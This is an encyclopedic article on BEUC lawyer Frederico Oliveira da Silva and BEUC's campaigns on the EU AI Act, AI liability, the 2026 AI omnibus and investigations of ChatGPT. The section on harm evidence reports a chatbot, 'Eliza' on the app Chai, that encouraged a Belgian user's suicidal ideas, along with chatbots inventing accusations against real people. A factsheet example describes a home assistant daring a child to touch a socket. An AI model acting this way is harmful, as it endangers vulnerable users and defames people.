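# Frederico Oliveira da Silva and BEUC on the EU AI Act, AI liability and generative AI

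## Oliveira da Silva, BEUC and the EU's AI rules

Frederico Oliveira da Silva is a lawyer who has represented BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, in debates over the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence. BEUC is a Brussels umbrella group of national consumer organisations. Since 2021 it has lobbied on the AI Act, the EU regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets safety and documentation duties for others, and on the separate laws that decide when people harmed by AI can get compensation. It has asked for a wider AI Act with stronger bans, investigations of chatbots such as ChatGPT, rules covering all generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video), and easier access to compensation.

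Most of the public record is BEUC's work and contains few of Oliveira da Silva's own words. He and his colleague Kasper Drazewski are named on the cover of *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021), BEUC's position paper on the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. Other people signed or spoke for the later documents.

### Career

Oliveira da Silva studied law at the University of Lisbon and the Université Catholique de Louvain, and holds a master's in EU law from the College of Europe in Bruges. Before BEUC he worked at a law firm in Lisbon and a public affairs consultancy in Brussels, according to the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*. The Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference lists him as a senior legal officer at BEUC who works on AI, cybersecurity and intellectual property. He also teaches European consumer policy at Sciences Po Lille as a part-time visiting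 lecturer.

He later became BEUC's deputy head of digital policy, probably by the end of 2024. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a lobby group for small technology firms, gives him that title on an undated speaker page. Its speaker index lists him close to the entries for its 2024 summit, which the European Business Council for Africa dates to 10 December 2024. The index seems to mix speakers from more than one year, so this timing is only a good guess. It loosely fits the two profiles, since the one with his older title mentions more than six years in public affairs and the one with his newer title mentions more than seven.

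It is unclear whether Oliveira da Silva is still deputy to Cláudio Teixeira, or still at BEUC at all, because his latest speaker page is from that summit. European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* for Teixeira and *Cláudio Teixeira*, a page from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, both list Teixeira as BEUC's head of digital policy. According to both pages, he has led BEUC's work on AI since 2021. Oliveira da Silva's own profiles place his work on AI in the same years, so the two men evidently shared the field.

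The rest of his public record consists of conference sessions. At CPDP he joined a panel called "Regulating AI through AI", organised by the Center for Cyber, Law and Policy at the University of Haifa. The events company Informa Connect listed him for a session on how regulators approach generative AI and whether it needs its own regulation. The listings give the session titles but not what he argued. Press interviews and signed articles by him are hard to find, so the 2021 paper comes closest to a statement of his views.

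### What BEUC is

BEUC takes its initials from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. Consumer groups from the six countries then in the European Economic Community founded it in 1962. It now has 42 member organisations from 31 countries, including Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and a Brussels secretariat of more than 50 people, according to BEUC's *Who we are*. The older profiles of Oliveira da Silva give 46 members from 32 countries. Individual consumers take their complaints to the national organisations, which BEUC represents before the EU institutions.

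The EU pays for a good part of this work. BEUC's *Financial Information* puts its 2024 income at €6,812,002. An EU operating grant supplied 35.2% of that, and EU-funded projects another 4.5%. Foundations supplied 29.9% and members' fees 27.6%. BEUC takes no money from companies.

About two fifths of BEUC's budget comes from the institutions it lobbies. The 2021 paper is some evidence that this does not make BEUC timid towards the Commission. Its cover carries the notice "Co-funded by the European Union", yet its introduction says the Commission's proposal "generally fails to address consumers' core concerns and expectations". A critic from industry could still object that public money is supporting one side of an argument over how far to regulate business. BEUC's refusal of corporate funding protects its independence from companies but does not answer that objection.

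BEUC's position papers go through a draft law article by article and propose changes. When a decision is close, BEUC makes the same points in letters to ministers, commissioners and members of the European Parliament, and it takes them to the public in press statements. BEUC's *Annual report 2024* lists 52 press reactions and 56 media interviews that year, along with 169 meetings with Commission staff below the rank of deputy director-general and one with a commissioner. From 2022 to 2024, BEUC and ANEC, its sister organisation for product standards, also ran a project to get civil society into the bodies that write technical standards for AI, and to keep those bodies away from questions of fundamental rights that belong to lawmakers.

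BEUC and its members also try to get existing laws enforced. BEUC has used coordinated complaints against the online marketplace Temu and against Meta, with several national organisations reporting the same company to their authorities at about the same time. This can be very slow. BEUC's *Digital rights* page reports that the Irish Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million for tracking people's location, close to eight years after members of the network first complained.

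BEUC also advised the Commission on AI before the AI Act existed. Ursula Pachl, for years its deputy director general, represented it on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as Principles for Data Economy's *Ursula Pachl (Deputy Director General)* records. That group published a definition of "AI system" in 2019, and the Commission's draft law echoed it, according to the 2021 paper. A seat on an advisory group gives a lobbyist a hearing and early knowledge of the Commission's thinking, but no vote on the law.

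### Who speaks for BEUC on AI

The cover of BEUC's 2021 paper lists Oliveira da Silva and Drazewski as contacts. This shows that they handled the subject and very probably did much of the drafting, but it is weaker evidence of authorship than a byline. The demands are BEUC's, and the paper uses "we" or "BEUC" throughout. ANEC co-wrote the chapter on standards.

BEUC's *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies* (2022), its main early paper on compensation, lists Alexandre Biard as the contact rather than Oliveira da Silva.

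Pachl was BEUC's public voice on generative AI in 2023, after ChatGPT had pushed the technology to the front of the debate. She supplied the quotations for BEUC's *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (March 2023), *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (June 2023) and *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (October 2023). She and Maryant Fernandez also signed BEUC's October letter to the AI Act negotiators. BEUC's position paper for the same negotiations, *AI and Generative AI* (July 2023), appeared on a web page without an author's name.

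Agustín Reyna became director general in June 2024 and has spoken for BEUC on AI since. That summer he told Armangau and Kroet, who interviewed him for Euronews in *New head of consumer group has AI, telco regulations in sights*, that many consumer products fall outside the scope of the AI Act. He also speaks for BEUC in *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026), its response to the package of amendments that delays and simplifies parts of the Act. *Srikar Govindaraju*, a profile from BEREC, the body of European telecoms regulators, lists Govindaraju as coordinator of BEUC's work on the Digital Omnibus, the wider reform that includes the AI package.

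### How the AI Act works

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones. It bans the riskiest few, including social scoring, in which someone rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly because of the score.

Most of the Act's duties apply to high-risk AI systems, the category below banned uses. A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes sorting job applications and judging creditworthiness. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Before sale, a system must also pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. Depending on the system,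 either an outside body or the developer carries out the assessment.

A third group of AI systems is subject only to transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and a business that publishes a deepfake must label it. The Act places almost no new duties on all other systems, such as spam filters and most video games.

This scheme depends on knowing what a system is for, which became a problem midway through the negotiations. The model behind ChatGPT can draft a recipe or screen job applicants, so no single use determines its risk. Lawmakers therefore added a chapter, absent from the Commission's 2021 draft, with separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

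The Act divides its duties mainly between two roles. The provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own business or service. For example, if a bank buys a program that scores loan applicants, the software company that built it is the provider and is responsible for design and documentation. The bank is the deployer and must follow the instructions and have a competent person oversee the results. An applicant the program rejects is neither. The 2021 draft also defined no role for consumers. It called the deployer the "user", a word most people would take to mean themselves, and BEUC objected that the definition covered only businesses and institutions.

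The Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and the 2021 draft barred national governments from restricting AI further unless the Act itself allowed it. The argument for this is that a company can sell across the whole EU under one set of rules. BEUC worried that the draft defined AI very broadly but imposed duties on only a narrow group of systems. A country that wanted to regulate an AI system outside the high-risk group might find that the Act had taken away its power to do so and put nothing in its place. If that reading is right, the Act would be worse than having no Act for those systems, which helps explain why BEUC welcomed the law but spent so much effort on its scope.

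### From proposal to law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law of this kind. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, then each settle their own amendments. The two texts usually differ, so negotiators from the three institutions meet behind closed doors, in what is called a trilogue, to agree on one. After this political deal, Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the final text, and the duties often begin in stages after that.

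Lobbyists time their papers to these steps. BEUC published its 2021 paper less than six months after the Commission's proposal, while Parliament and Council were still forming their views. By July 2023 both institutions had finished their texts, so a useful paper would say which one to follow on each subject. Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* reported that BEUC preferred Parliament's version on a large majority of points. BEUC released its October statement the day before a trilogue session. Because the trilogue is closed, an outsider can compare BEUC's demands with the final text but can rarely show that BEUC caused a change.

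The AI Act took about three years to get from proposal to adoption, while the AI omnibus, which amends it, took about seven months. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) followed in February. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament adopted the package in June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). BEUC regretted the result, which it saw as a loss of protection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, made the opposite criticism, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complaining that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding.

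### Preventing harm and paying for it

The AI Act mostly aims to prevent harm. It sets rules for companies, and authorities can fine those that break them or take their systems off the market. Liability law determines who compensates victims after harm occurs.

BEUC's *Proposal for an AI Liability Directive* (2023) gives the example of an insurance company that refuses someone a policy because its AI system used biased or incorrect data. The example shows why a consumer might need both preventive rules and liability rules. Preventive rules might have required the developer to check the data. If the developer didn't, an authority may fine it, but the fine goes to the public purse and the person still has no policy or compensation. To get compensation, the person needs a legal claim, and ordinary fault rules require them to prove that somebody did something wrong and that this caused the loss.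 The proof may be in technical records that only the company holds.

In September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives on liability. A directive, unlike a regulation, sets aims that each country then writes into its own law. One proposal revised the Product Liability Directive of 1985, under which producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims to prove fault-based claims. The European Commission (2022) argued for the AI Liability Directive partly on behalf of business, citing a 2020 survey in which liability was the leading external obstacle for companies that planned to use AI but had not yet begun, at 43%. The revised Product Liability Directive became law. The Commission dropped the AI Liability Directive, and BEUC's *Joint letter* with other civil society groups asked for a replacement.

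### Timeline

- **April 2021:** the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- **October 2021:** BEUC publishes the position paper that names Oliveira da Silva and Drazewski.
- **September 2022:** the Commission proposes the two liability directives.
- **March and June 2023:** BEUC calls for an investigation of ChatGPT and similar chatbots; consumer groups in 14 countries then take the matter to their national authorities.
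- **December 2023:** Parliament, Council and Commission reach a political agreement on the AI Act.
- **2024:** the EU adopts the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.
- **February 2025:** the Commission announces the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive.
- **May and June 2026:** negotiators agree on the AI omnibus, and Parliament and Council adopt it.
- **Late 2026:** BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* welcomes the Digital Fairness Act, a proposal against unfair commercial practices online, on the day before the Commission is due to publish it.

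## Which AI systems and practices the AI Act should restrict

BEUC's main complaint about the Commission's 2021 draft was that it left out most of the AI that consumers meet in daily life. Monique Goyens, then BEUC's director general, made this complaint on the day of the proposal in BEUC's *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021), saying that people should be able to trust any AI product, whatever its risk label. The October 2021 paper that names Oliveira da Silva and Drazewski turned the complaint into a long list of amendments.

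### Scope and outside checks

Under Article 6 of the draft, AI built into a product was high-risk only if it was a safety component and EU law already required an outside body to check the product. For systems outside the high-risk group, the draft relied mostly on voluntary codes of conduct. BEUC objected that smart meters, connected toys, virtual assistants and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media would fall outside the high-risk group.

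The draft barred stricter national rules, an approach known as maximum harmonisation, so governments might not have been able to fill the gap. BEUC cited the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius for this reading and asked for an amendment to let countries add limits in the public interest. The final Act keeps the sentence that BEUC wanted to change. It also leaves EU consumer and product safety law in force, so the gap is narrower than BEUC's argument suggests.

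BEUC also doubted that Annex III could keep up with the technology. Under the proposal, the Commission could add a use only if it fell within an area already on the list and posed a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A new way of overcharging people would probably not qualify. The final Act kept both limits.

BEUC accepted that duties should rise with risk, but wanted every system to meet binding minimum requirements, including transparency, fairness and non-discrimination. Each provider would classify its own system as low, medium or high risk and check that it broke none of the bans. Providers of medium-risk systems would have to keep records and report to authorities. High-risk systems would need a conformity assessment by an outside body, and the provider would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority before selling the system. BEUC wanted outside assessment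 because a company judging whether its own product is ready has a conflict of interest, since it also wants to sell the product quickly.

The best argument for the common minimum is that an AI system's category makes no difference to a person harmed by it. The minimum's weakness is that it is vague. BEUC wanted all AI to be "fair" to individuals and society but gave little idea of how the maker of a photo-sorting app, for example, would prove that the app was fair.

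The Commission had considered duties for all AI and rejected them. In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, with up to €7,500 more for verification. Spending that on a harmless system would add very little safety. The Commission also defended self-assessment, arguing that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI.

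This last argument has held up fairly well. BEUC's plan would have needed many more assessors, and one reason Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties in 2026 was that countries had been slow to set up the bodies and procedures for conformity assessment. But even when assessors are scarce, companies that assess their own products have a conflict of interest.

### Manipulation

BEUC welcomed the idea of banning some practices, but thought the draft's two bans on manipulation would prohibit very little. The first covered AI that used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second covered AI that exploited people's age or disability, and was also limited to physical or psychological harm.

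Both bans applied only to AI used "in order to" distort behaviour. An authority would have had to prove what the company intended, which EU law on unfair commercial practices does not require. BEUC thought this would make the bans unenforceable. The word "subliminal" was also a problem because it excluded from protection anyone who had even the slightest suspicion of being manipulated. It would therefore not cover a cancellation page that openly wears people down.

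Limiting the bans to physical and psychological harm left out financial loss, the harm consumers are most likely to suffer. BEUC's example was an insurer that raises prices for the loyal customers it thinks least likely to switch. The ban on exploiting vulnerability also did not cover temporary states such as grief.

BEUC went further and argued that every consumer is vulnerable online, because businesses know their customers' habits and design the screens they use, while customers can see little of how those screens work. Academics call this "digital asymmetry". The idea describes online selling well but is a difficult basis for a ban, because if everyone is always vulnerable, a ban on exploiting vulnerability could cover almost any personalised advertisement. BEUC's answer was to make companies prove that they had complied, which would help with enforcement but would not define when persuasion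 becomes exploitation.

BEUC drew part of its evidence from a survey in nine countries in November and December 2019, summarised in its *Artificial intelligence what consumers say* (2020). In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 64% of respondents agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumer decisions, as did 52% in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. According to BEUC's full report, the panels had just over 1,000 people in each of the first four countries and 1,500 in each of the other five.

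The samples are respectable, but the figures are evidence of distrust, not of how often manipulation happens, because most people can't tell whether a company has used AI on them. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticised the survey for having no benchmarks. For example, the survey covered bad service from automated systems but not from human staff. The manipulation figure has the same weakness, since it does not separate distrust of AI from distrust of companies in general.

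BEUC had better evidence in two experiments on dark patterns, screen designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz published them in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In the first, they offered a data protection plan to a large sample of American adults and randomly varied the screens for refusing it. When people had a plain choice between accepting and declining, 11.3% accepted. A mild version, which labelled acceptance as recommended and added steps to refusing, raised acceptance to 25.8%. An aggressive version, which also made people wait through extra pages and answer a confusingly worded question, raised it to 41.9%.

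The aggressive version made people angry and still got the most sign-ups, which strongly supports BEUC's case against the "subliminal" test. But the experiments did not involve AI, and everyone in a group saw the same fixed screens, so the results do not show that AI makes manipulation worse. They could even support addressing manipulation through consumer law, which covers every seller, instead of the AI Act, because an ordinary web form can have this effect.

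The Commission took roughly that view in 2021, leaving most manipulation of adults to consumer, data protection and digital services law. Its 2024 review of consumer law found that the existing directives were becoming less effective against dark patterns and personalisation, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 would add nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness. BEUC supports it, but Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions. If it passes, consumer law may provide some of what BEUC first asked for in the AI Act.

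### Imanol's holiday flat

BEUC's unsigned November 2022 factsheet, *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection*, illustrates the demands with invented consumers. One, Imanol from France, wants to rent a flat in Rome for a weekend. The rental platform's software scans his social media, predicts that he will want to party and gives him a low score, so he can't book a flat that suits him and fits his budget. The software resembles a system for scoring customers' trustworthiness from online data, which Airbnb described in a patent that BEUC had cited in 2021. BEUC did not claim that Airbnb was using it.

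The 2021 draft of the AI Act would not have helped Imanol, though data protection law might have. Its ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities and those acting for them. Annex III did not list holiday rentals, so the platform would have had no duty to check its data or have a person oversee the result. The transparency rules did not cover trust scores either.

Imanol would probably win under the final Act. Article 5 now covers private companies, and it applies to scores based on social behaviour or predicted personal characteristics, which fits a guess that someone will hold a party. The score must also lead to unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. Imanol's social media posts had nothing to do with renting flats, and losing the booking is clearly unfavourable. The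 platform's best defence may be that it evaluated him only once, while the Act requires an evaluation "over a certain period of time".

Imanol's case would be much harder if the platform had used complaints from hosts whose flats he had damaged. The data would then come from the same setting, and refusing him might be proportionate. BEUC wanted a ban regardless of where the data came from or whether the treatment was proportionate. Lawmakers rightly did not go that far, because a host has a fair interest in knowing about past damage. But if the ban does not apply, Imanol is in the same position as in 2021, because holiday rentals are still not in Annex III.

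### What the final Act gave BEUC

| Subject | What BEUC wanted | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | A ban for public and private bodies, whatever the source of the data | A ban for both, limited to unrelated settings or disproportionate treatment |
| Manipulation | Economic harm included; no "subliminal" or intent test | Covers deceptive techniques and harmful effects without proof of intent to distort behaviour; harm must be significant |
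| Emotion recognition | A ban except for health and research | A ban in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions; high-risk elsewhere |
| Insurance | High-risk status | High-risk status for life and health insurance only |
| Toys and assistants | Binding duties for all of them | Toys are high-risk only if the AI has a safety role and the toy needs outside checking; assistants must disclose that they are AI |
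| Outside assessment | Required for every high-risk system | Among Annex III uses, only some biometric systems need it; products follow their own safety laws |
| Article 6 filter | No self-exemption for listed uses | Providers may declare a listed use not high-risk, unless it profiles people |

BEUC got more of what it wanted on the bans than on other issues. The manipulation ban can now cover financial loss, though it is unclear whether small overcharges to many people add up to "significant" harm. The ban on exploiting vulnerability now mentions a person's social or economic situation, but not grief or other temporary distress.

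BEUC partly succeeded on emotion recognition. The 2021 draft only required companies to tell people about it. BEUC cited psychologists who had found that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. This is a good reason not to use such software in decisions about people, but it also weakens the case for BEUC's health exception, since the software would be no more accurate in a clinic. BEUC also noticed that the draft's definition of emotion recognition covered only data detailed enough to identify someone, so a shop could have avoided the rules by analysing faces anonymously. The final definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data can identify someone.

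BEUC mostly lost on the Act's scope. Parliament's 2023 text had included general principles for all AI, but in the final Act they survive only in a non-binding recital. Barbara, another character in the factsheet, pays more for car insurance because she lives in a poor area, but the high-risk rules on insurance cover only life and health policies. Lisa, aged four, has a home assistant that dares her to put her finger in an electrical socket, and the Act would require little more than disclosure that she is talking to a machine.

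Negotiators added the Article 6 filter, which lets a provider decide that a system used in an Annex III area is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The filter has a sensible purpose, since a program that puts job applications into a standard format should not need the same paperwork as one that ranks the applicants. BEUC and more than 100 other organisations objected in October 2023 that providers would benefit from deciding that their own systems were not high-risk. For consumers, much of this objection is answered because the filter excludes systems that profile people, such as those that score individual borrowers. BEUC itself had proposed in 2021 that providers classify their own systems, though only alongside a fixed high-risk list.

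BEUC gave its overall verdict in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* on 9 December 2023, just after the political deal. Ursula Pachl called the consumer protections "underwhelming". She praised the social scoring ban, the treatment of insurance, and the new ways to complain and bring collective claims, but criticised the weak rules for toys, assistants and the models behind ChatGPT. The praise on insurance was a little generous, because the Act leaves out many kinds of insurance.

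### The AI omnibus

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which had not yet started to apply. The duties would begin six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. It would also stop requiring providers that used the Article 6 filter to register their systems, let more companies process sensitive data to find bias, and extend small firms' lighter duties to companies with up to 750 employees.

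In February 2026 BEUC opposed most of this in a paper that Cláudio Teixeira coordinated. Registration was the only public check on the filter, and BEUC thought it added almost no burden because providers already had to document their reasons. On the delay, BEUC repeated a complaint from civil society and standards groups that the companies asking for more time were largely the ones holding up the standards. It asked that any extension at least be fixed and non-renewable.

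A bigger threat came from Parliament, which voted in March to take many consumer products out of the Act's direct scope. BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) listed toys, smartwatches and medical devices among these products. In April, BEUC's *AI Omnibus*, a two-page paper for the trilogue, asked negotiators to keep the scope intact and the register detailed. It also warned that a proposed ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, could affect open-source models if badly drafted.

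The case for delay is practical. The standards that give companies a recognised way to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities. Lawmakers argued in the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the adopted omnibus, that keeping the original date would raise costs without justification. This is reasonable whoever caused the hold-up, though a later date also rewards any company that contributed to it. Critics on the other side, such as Raposo, wanted the duties lightened as well as postponed. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far.

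The omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, delays of sixteen and twelve months. BEUC got the fixed dates it had asked for as a fallback, but against its wishes, systems already on sale remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged loan-scoring program well after 2027.

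Generative AI systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial. The nudification ban took effect the same day. It covers providers whose systems are meant to make nudified images, or foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards, which partly addresses BEUC's worry about open-source models.

Filtered systems must still appear in the public register, but because of the omnibus, their entries no longer include the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk or the list of countries where it is on sale. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but consumer groups can't, and BEUC had wanted the register so that outsiders could spot misuse. The saving for companies looks tiny, so BEUC has the stronger argument.

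The rules on sensitive data are harder to judge. To check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently, a developer may need to know people's ethnicity. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for this purpose, and the omnibus extends that permission to deployers of those systems and to other AI. The company must show that other data would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, pass none of it on and delete it afterwards, so BEUC's phrase on the day of the May deal, "uncontrolled processing", is too strong. But the company decides for itself whether it meets these conditions, with no outside approval beforehand, and this was BEUC's more careful objection in February.

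BEUC welcomed the decision to keep toys and medical devices in the Act. The Act no longer covers machinery directly, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU machinery law by August 2028. Agustín Reyna, speaking for BEUC, said the deal removed "critical AI systems from the rules". That will be true only if the Commission misses the deadline or writes weaker requirements.

A product no longer counts as high-risk if it needs outside checking only because of radio interference or similar risks unrelated to health and safety. AI that only assists users or adds convenience does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. These less visible changes may matter more for connected toys and home devices.

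BEUC also feared that the Commission could later narrow the Act without a new law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, that remove particular duties for AI in products where another EU law protects people at least as well. These acts may not lower the overall level of protection, and either Parliament or Council can block one within three months, or six if they extend the period.

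## Investigating ChatGPT and regulating generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a year and a half after the Commission drafted the AI Act with other kinds of AI in mind. In 2023 BEUC asked authorities to apply existing law to chatbots immediately, and asked lawmakers to add rules to the Act for all generative AI. Ursula Pachl spoke for BEUC throughout this campaign, and it is unclear how much of the work behind it Oliveira da Silva did.

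### The calls for an investigation

The campaign began on 30 March 2023, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US civil society group, complained about OpenAI's GPT-4 model to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law. According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint*, the group wanted the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of GPT until safeguards were in place. It also wanted independent assessments before and after each launch. The same day, BEUC publicly called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots, but did not ask them to halt deployment.

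In April BEUC wrote to two networks of national authorities. On 12 April it wrote to the Consumer Safety Network, which deals with dangerous products, and drew attention to mental health. On 21 April it wrote to the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network, which enforces rules on advertising, selling and contracts across borders. Foo reports in *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* that Pachl asked the consumer protection authorities to find out where chatbots were already in use and how to prevent harm.

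National consumer groups took up the call on 20 June, when the Norwegian Consumer Council, a BEUC member, published *Ghost in the machine* (2023), a long study of the subject. BEUC said that groups from 14 countries were alerting their authorities. Its list has groups from 13 countries, plus France's UFC-Que Choisir, which supported the action by publishing a warning to consumers. This probably explains why some reports said 13. Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* also wrongly described all 13 as EU countries, although Iceland, Norway and North Macedonia are not in the EU. Da Re (2023), an Italian member of the European Parliament, repeated the error in a question to the Commission, *Artificial intelligence and consumer protection*.

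BEUC's main argument was that people were already using chatbots, but the AI Act would not apply for years. The Norwegian Consumer Council expected it to apply fully in April or May 2026 at the earliest, but the AI omnibus later postponed the high-risk duties past that date. Even then, the Commission's draft would have required little of an ordinary chatbot beyond disclosure that it was a machine. Finn Myrstad, the council's director of digital policy, argued in its *New report* (2023) that existing laws could deal with many of the problems in the meantime.

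### What existing law could require of a chatbot

Among existing laws, data protection law applied most clearly to chatbots. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a developer needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, to train a model on personal data from the web. People can also ask a company to correct or erase the data it holds about them. A false statement about a real person still counts as personal data, so anyone a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime can in principle demand a correction. OpenAI warned in its privacy policy that it might not be able to make one. The Norwegian Consumer Council therefore doubted that the company could comply with the GDPR at all.

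Consumer law bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices. It could require companies to label advertisements in their chatbots' answers and stop shopping assistants from giving false information about products. It is less clear whether a company breaks the law when its chatbot makes a lonely user feel guilty about leaving. The ban covers practices that lead people to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The Commission's 2021 guidelines treat continuing to use a service as such a decision, but they do not bind the courts.

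BEUC's case was weakest on product safety. The directive in force in 2023 required producers to sell only safe products, but it mentioned neither software nor mental health. The General Product Safety Regulation, which replaced it in December 2024, covers both and requires producers to consider how a product may learn and change. BEUC's request to safety authorities in April 2023 therefore relied on a law that might not have covered ChatGPT, but the same request would have a much firmer basis today.

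### The evidence of harm

In its letter to the safety authorities, BEUC cited a suicide in Belgium that followed weeks of chatbot use, chatbots' made-up accusations against real people, and distress among users of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner.

The Belgian man, whom the press called Pierre, was a researcher worried about climate change. He had talked intensely for six weeks with "Eliza", a chatbot on the app Chai. Inquirer's *Belgian man's conversations with chatbot lead to suicide* summarises reporting by the newspaper La Libre Belgique, which relied on chats his widow shared. In those chats, the bot never contradicted him and encouraged the idea that he should sacrifice himself.

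The chats are good evidence of what the product did, but they cannot show whether Pierre would have lived without it, because he was already anxious and becoming isolated, and anxious people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. One case also cannot show how often this happens. BEUC's later report *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced in partnership with a law clinic at Sciences Po, overstates the bot's proven role in a footnote that says it "convinced him". Eliza was also another company's product, so the case is weak evidence about ChatGPT's safeguards.

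A safety authority has to decide whether a product is safe, not prove that it caused a death. Under the precautionary principle, it may act before the science is certain. A chatbot that encourages suicidal thoughts and does not direct the person to help is plainly unsafe. The Belgian case was therefore a good reason to investigate Chai, and a fair reason to check whether other chatbots behaved the same way.

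The Replika evidence is harder to interpret. Some of the best-known cases of distress among users came in early 2023, after the company removed erotic conversation from the app and users felt they had lost a partner. This shows that people can become attached enough for a software update to hurt them, but not that Replika leaves its users worse off overall, since some were lonely before using it and may have found it a comfort.

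Causation is much less of a problem with the invented accusations. The false statement is itself the wrong, and anyone can check it.

### What the authorities did

Niko Härting, a technology lawyer in Berlin, expected nothing to come of BEUC's call. He told Meyer that there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting against OpenAI while the AI Act was still under negotiation. According to *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023), France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, thought that blocking ChatGPT was the wrong answer and that it would be better to regulate innovation in line with the country's principles. His objection did not really apply to BEUC, which had asked for investigations, not a block.

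On 31 March, the day after BEUC's call, the Italian data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. The order came so soon after the call that BEUC is very unlikely to have prompted it. The authority gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet demands that included age checks, a way to correct personal data and a review of its legal basis for training. OpenAI added an opt-out from training, a way to request erasure and a new privacy notice, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

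An authority used a law from before ChatGPT to get changes to the product within a month, which is the best evidence for BEUC's view that existing law could work quickly. But the changes were fairly shallow. As the Norwegian Consumer Council pointed out, people can opt out of training only if they know that a company has trained a model on their data, and most do not. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI said it would appeal, so the fine does not settle whether the training was lawful.

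Other data protection authorities acted in April 2023. The French authority began reviewing five complaints about ChatGPT, the Spanish one opened an investigation on its own initiative, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force. Härting was right in the narrow sense that the task force only coordinated national work, but he would have been wrong about national regulators.

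The consumer protection network did much less. By November 2023 it had made informal contact with AI companies and thought that generative AI "merits further investigation", according to draft minutes in the European Commission's *2nd Meeting of the High-Level Group for the Digital Markets Act* (2023). The network also mentioned an investigation in Hungary. BEUC had asked for urgent action seven months earlier. In November the network also carried out its large annual check of a consumer market, which covered influencers.

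The network was free to do this. The European Commission's *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024) explains that the authorities have no duty to act even on a formal alert from a recognised consumer group, though many such alerts do lead to action. A public reply from the safety network is hard to find. In the United States, by contrast, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI by October 2023, covering its data collection and ChatGPT's false statements.

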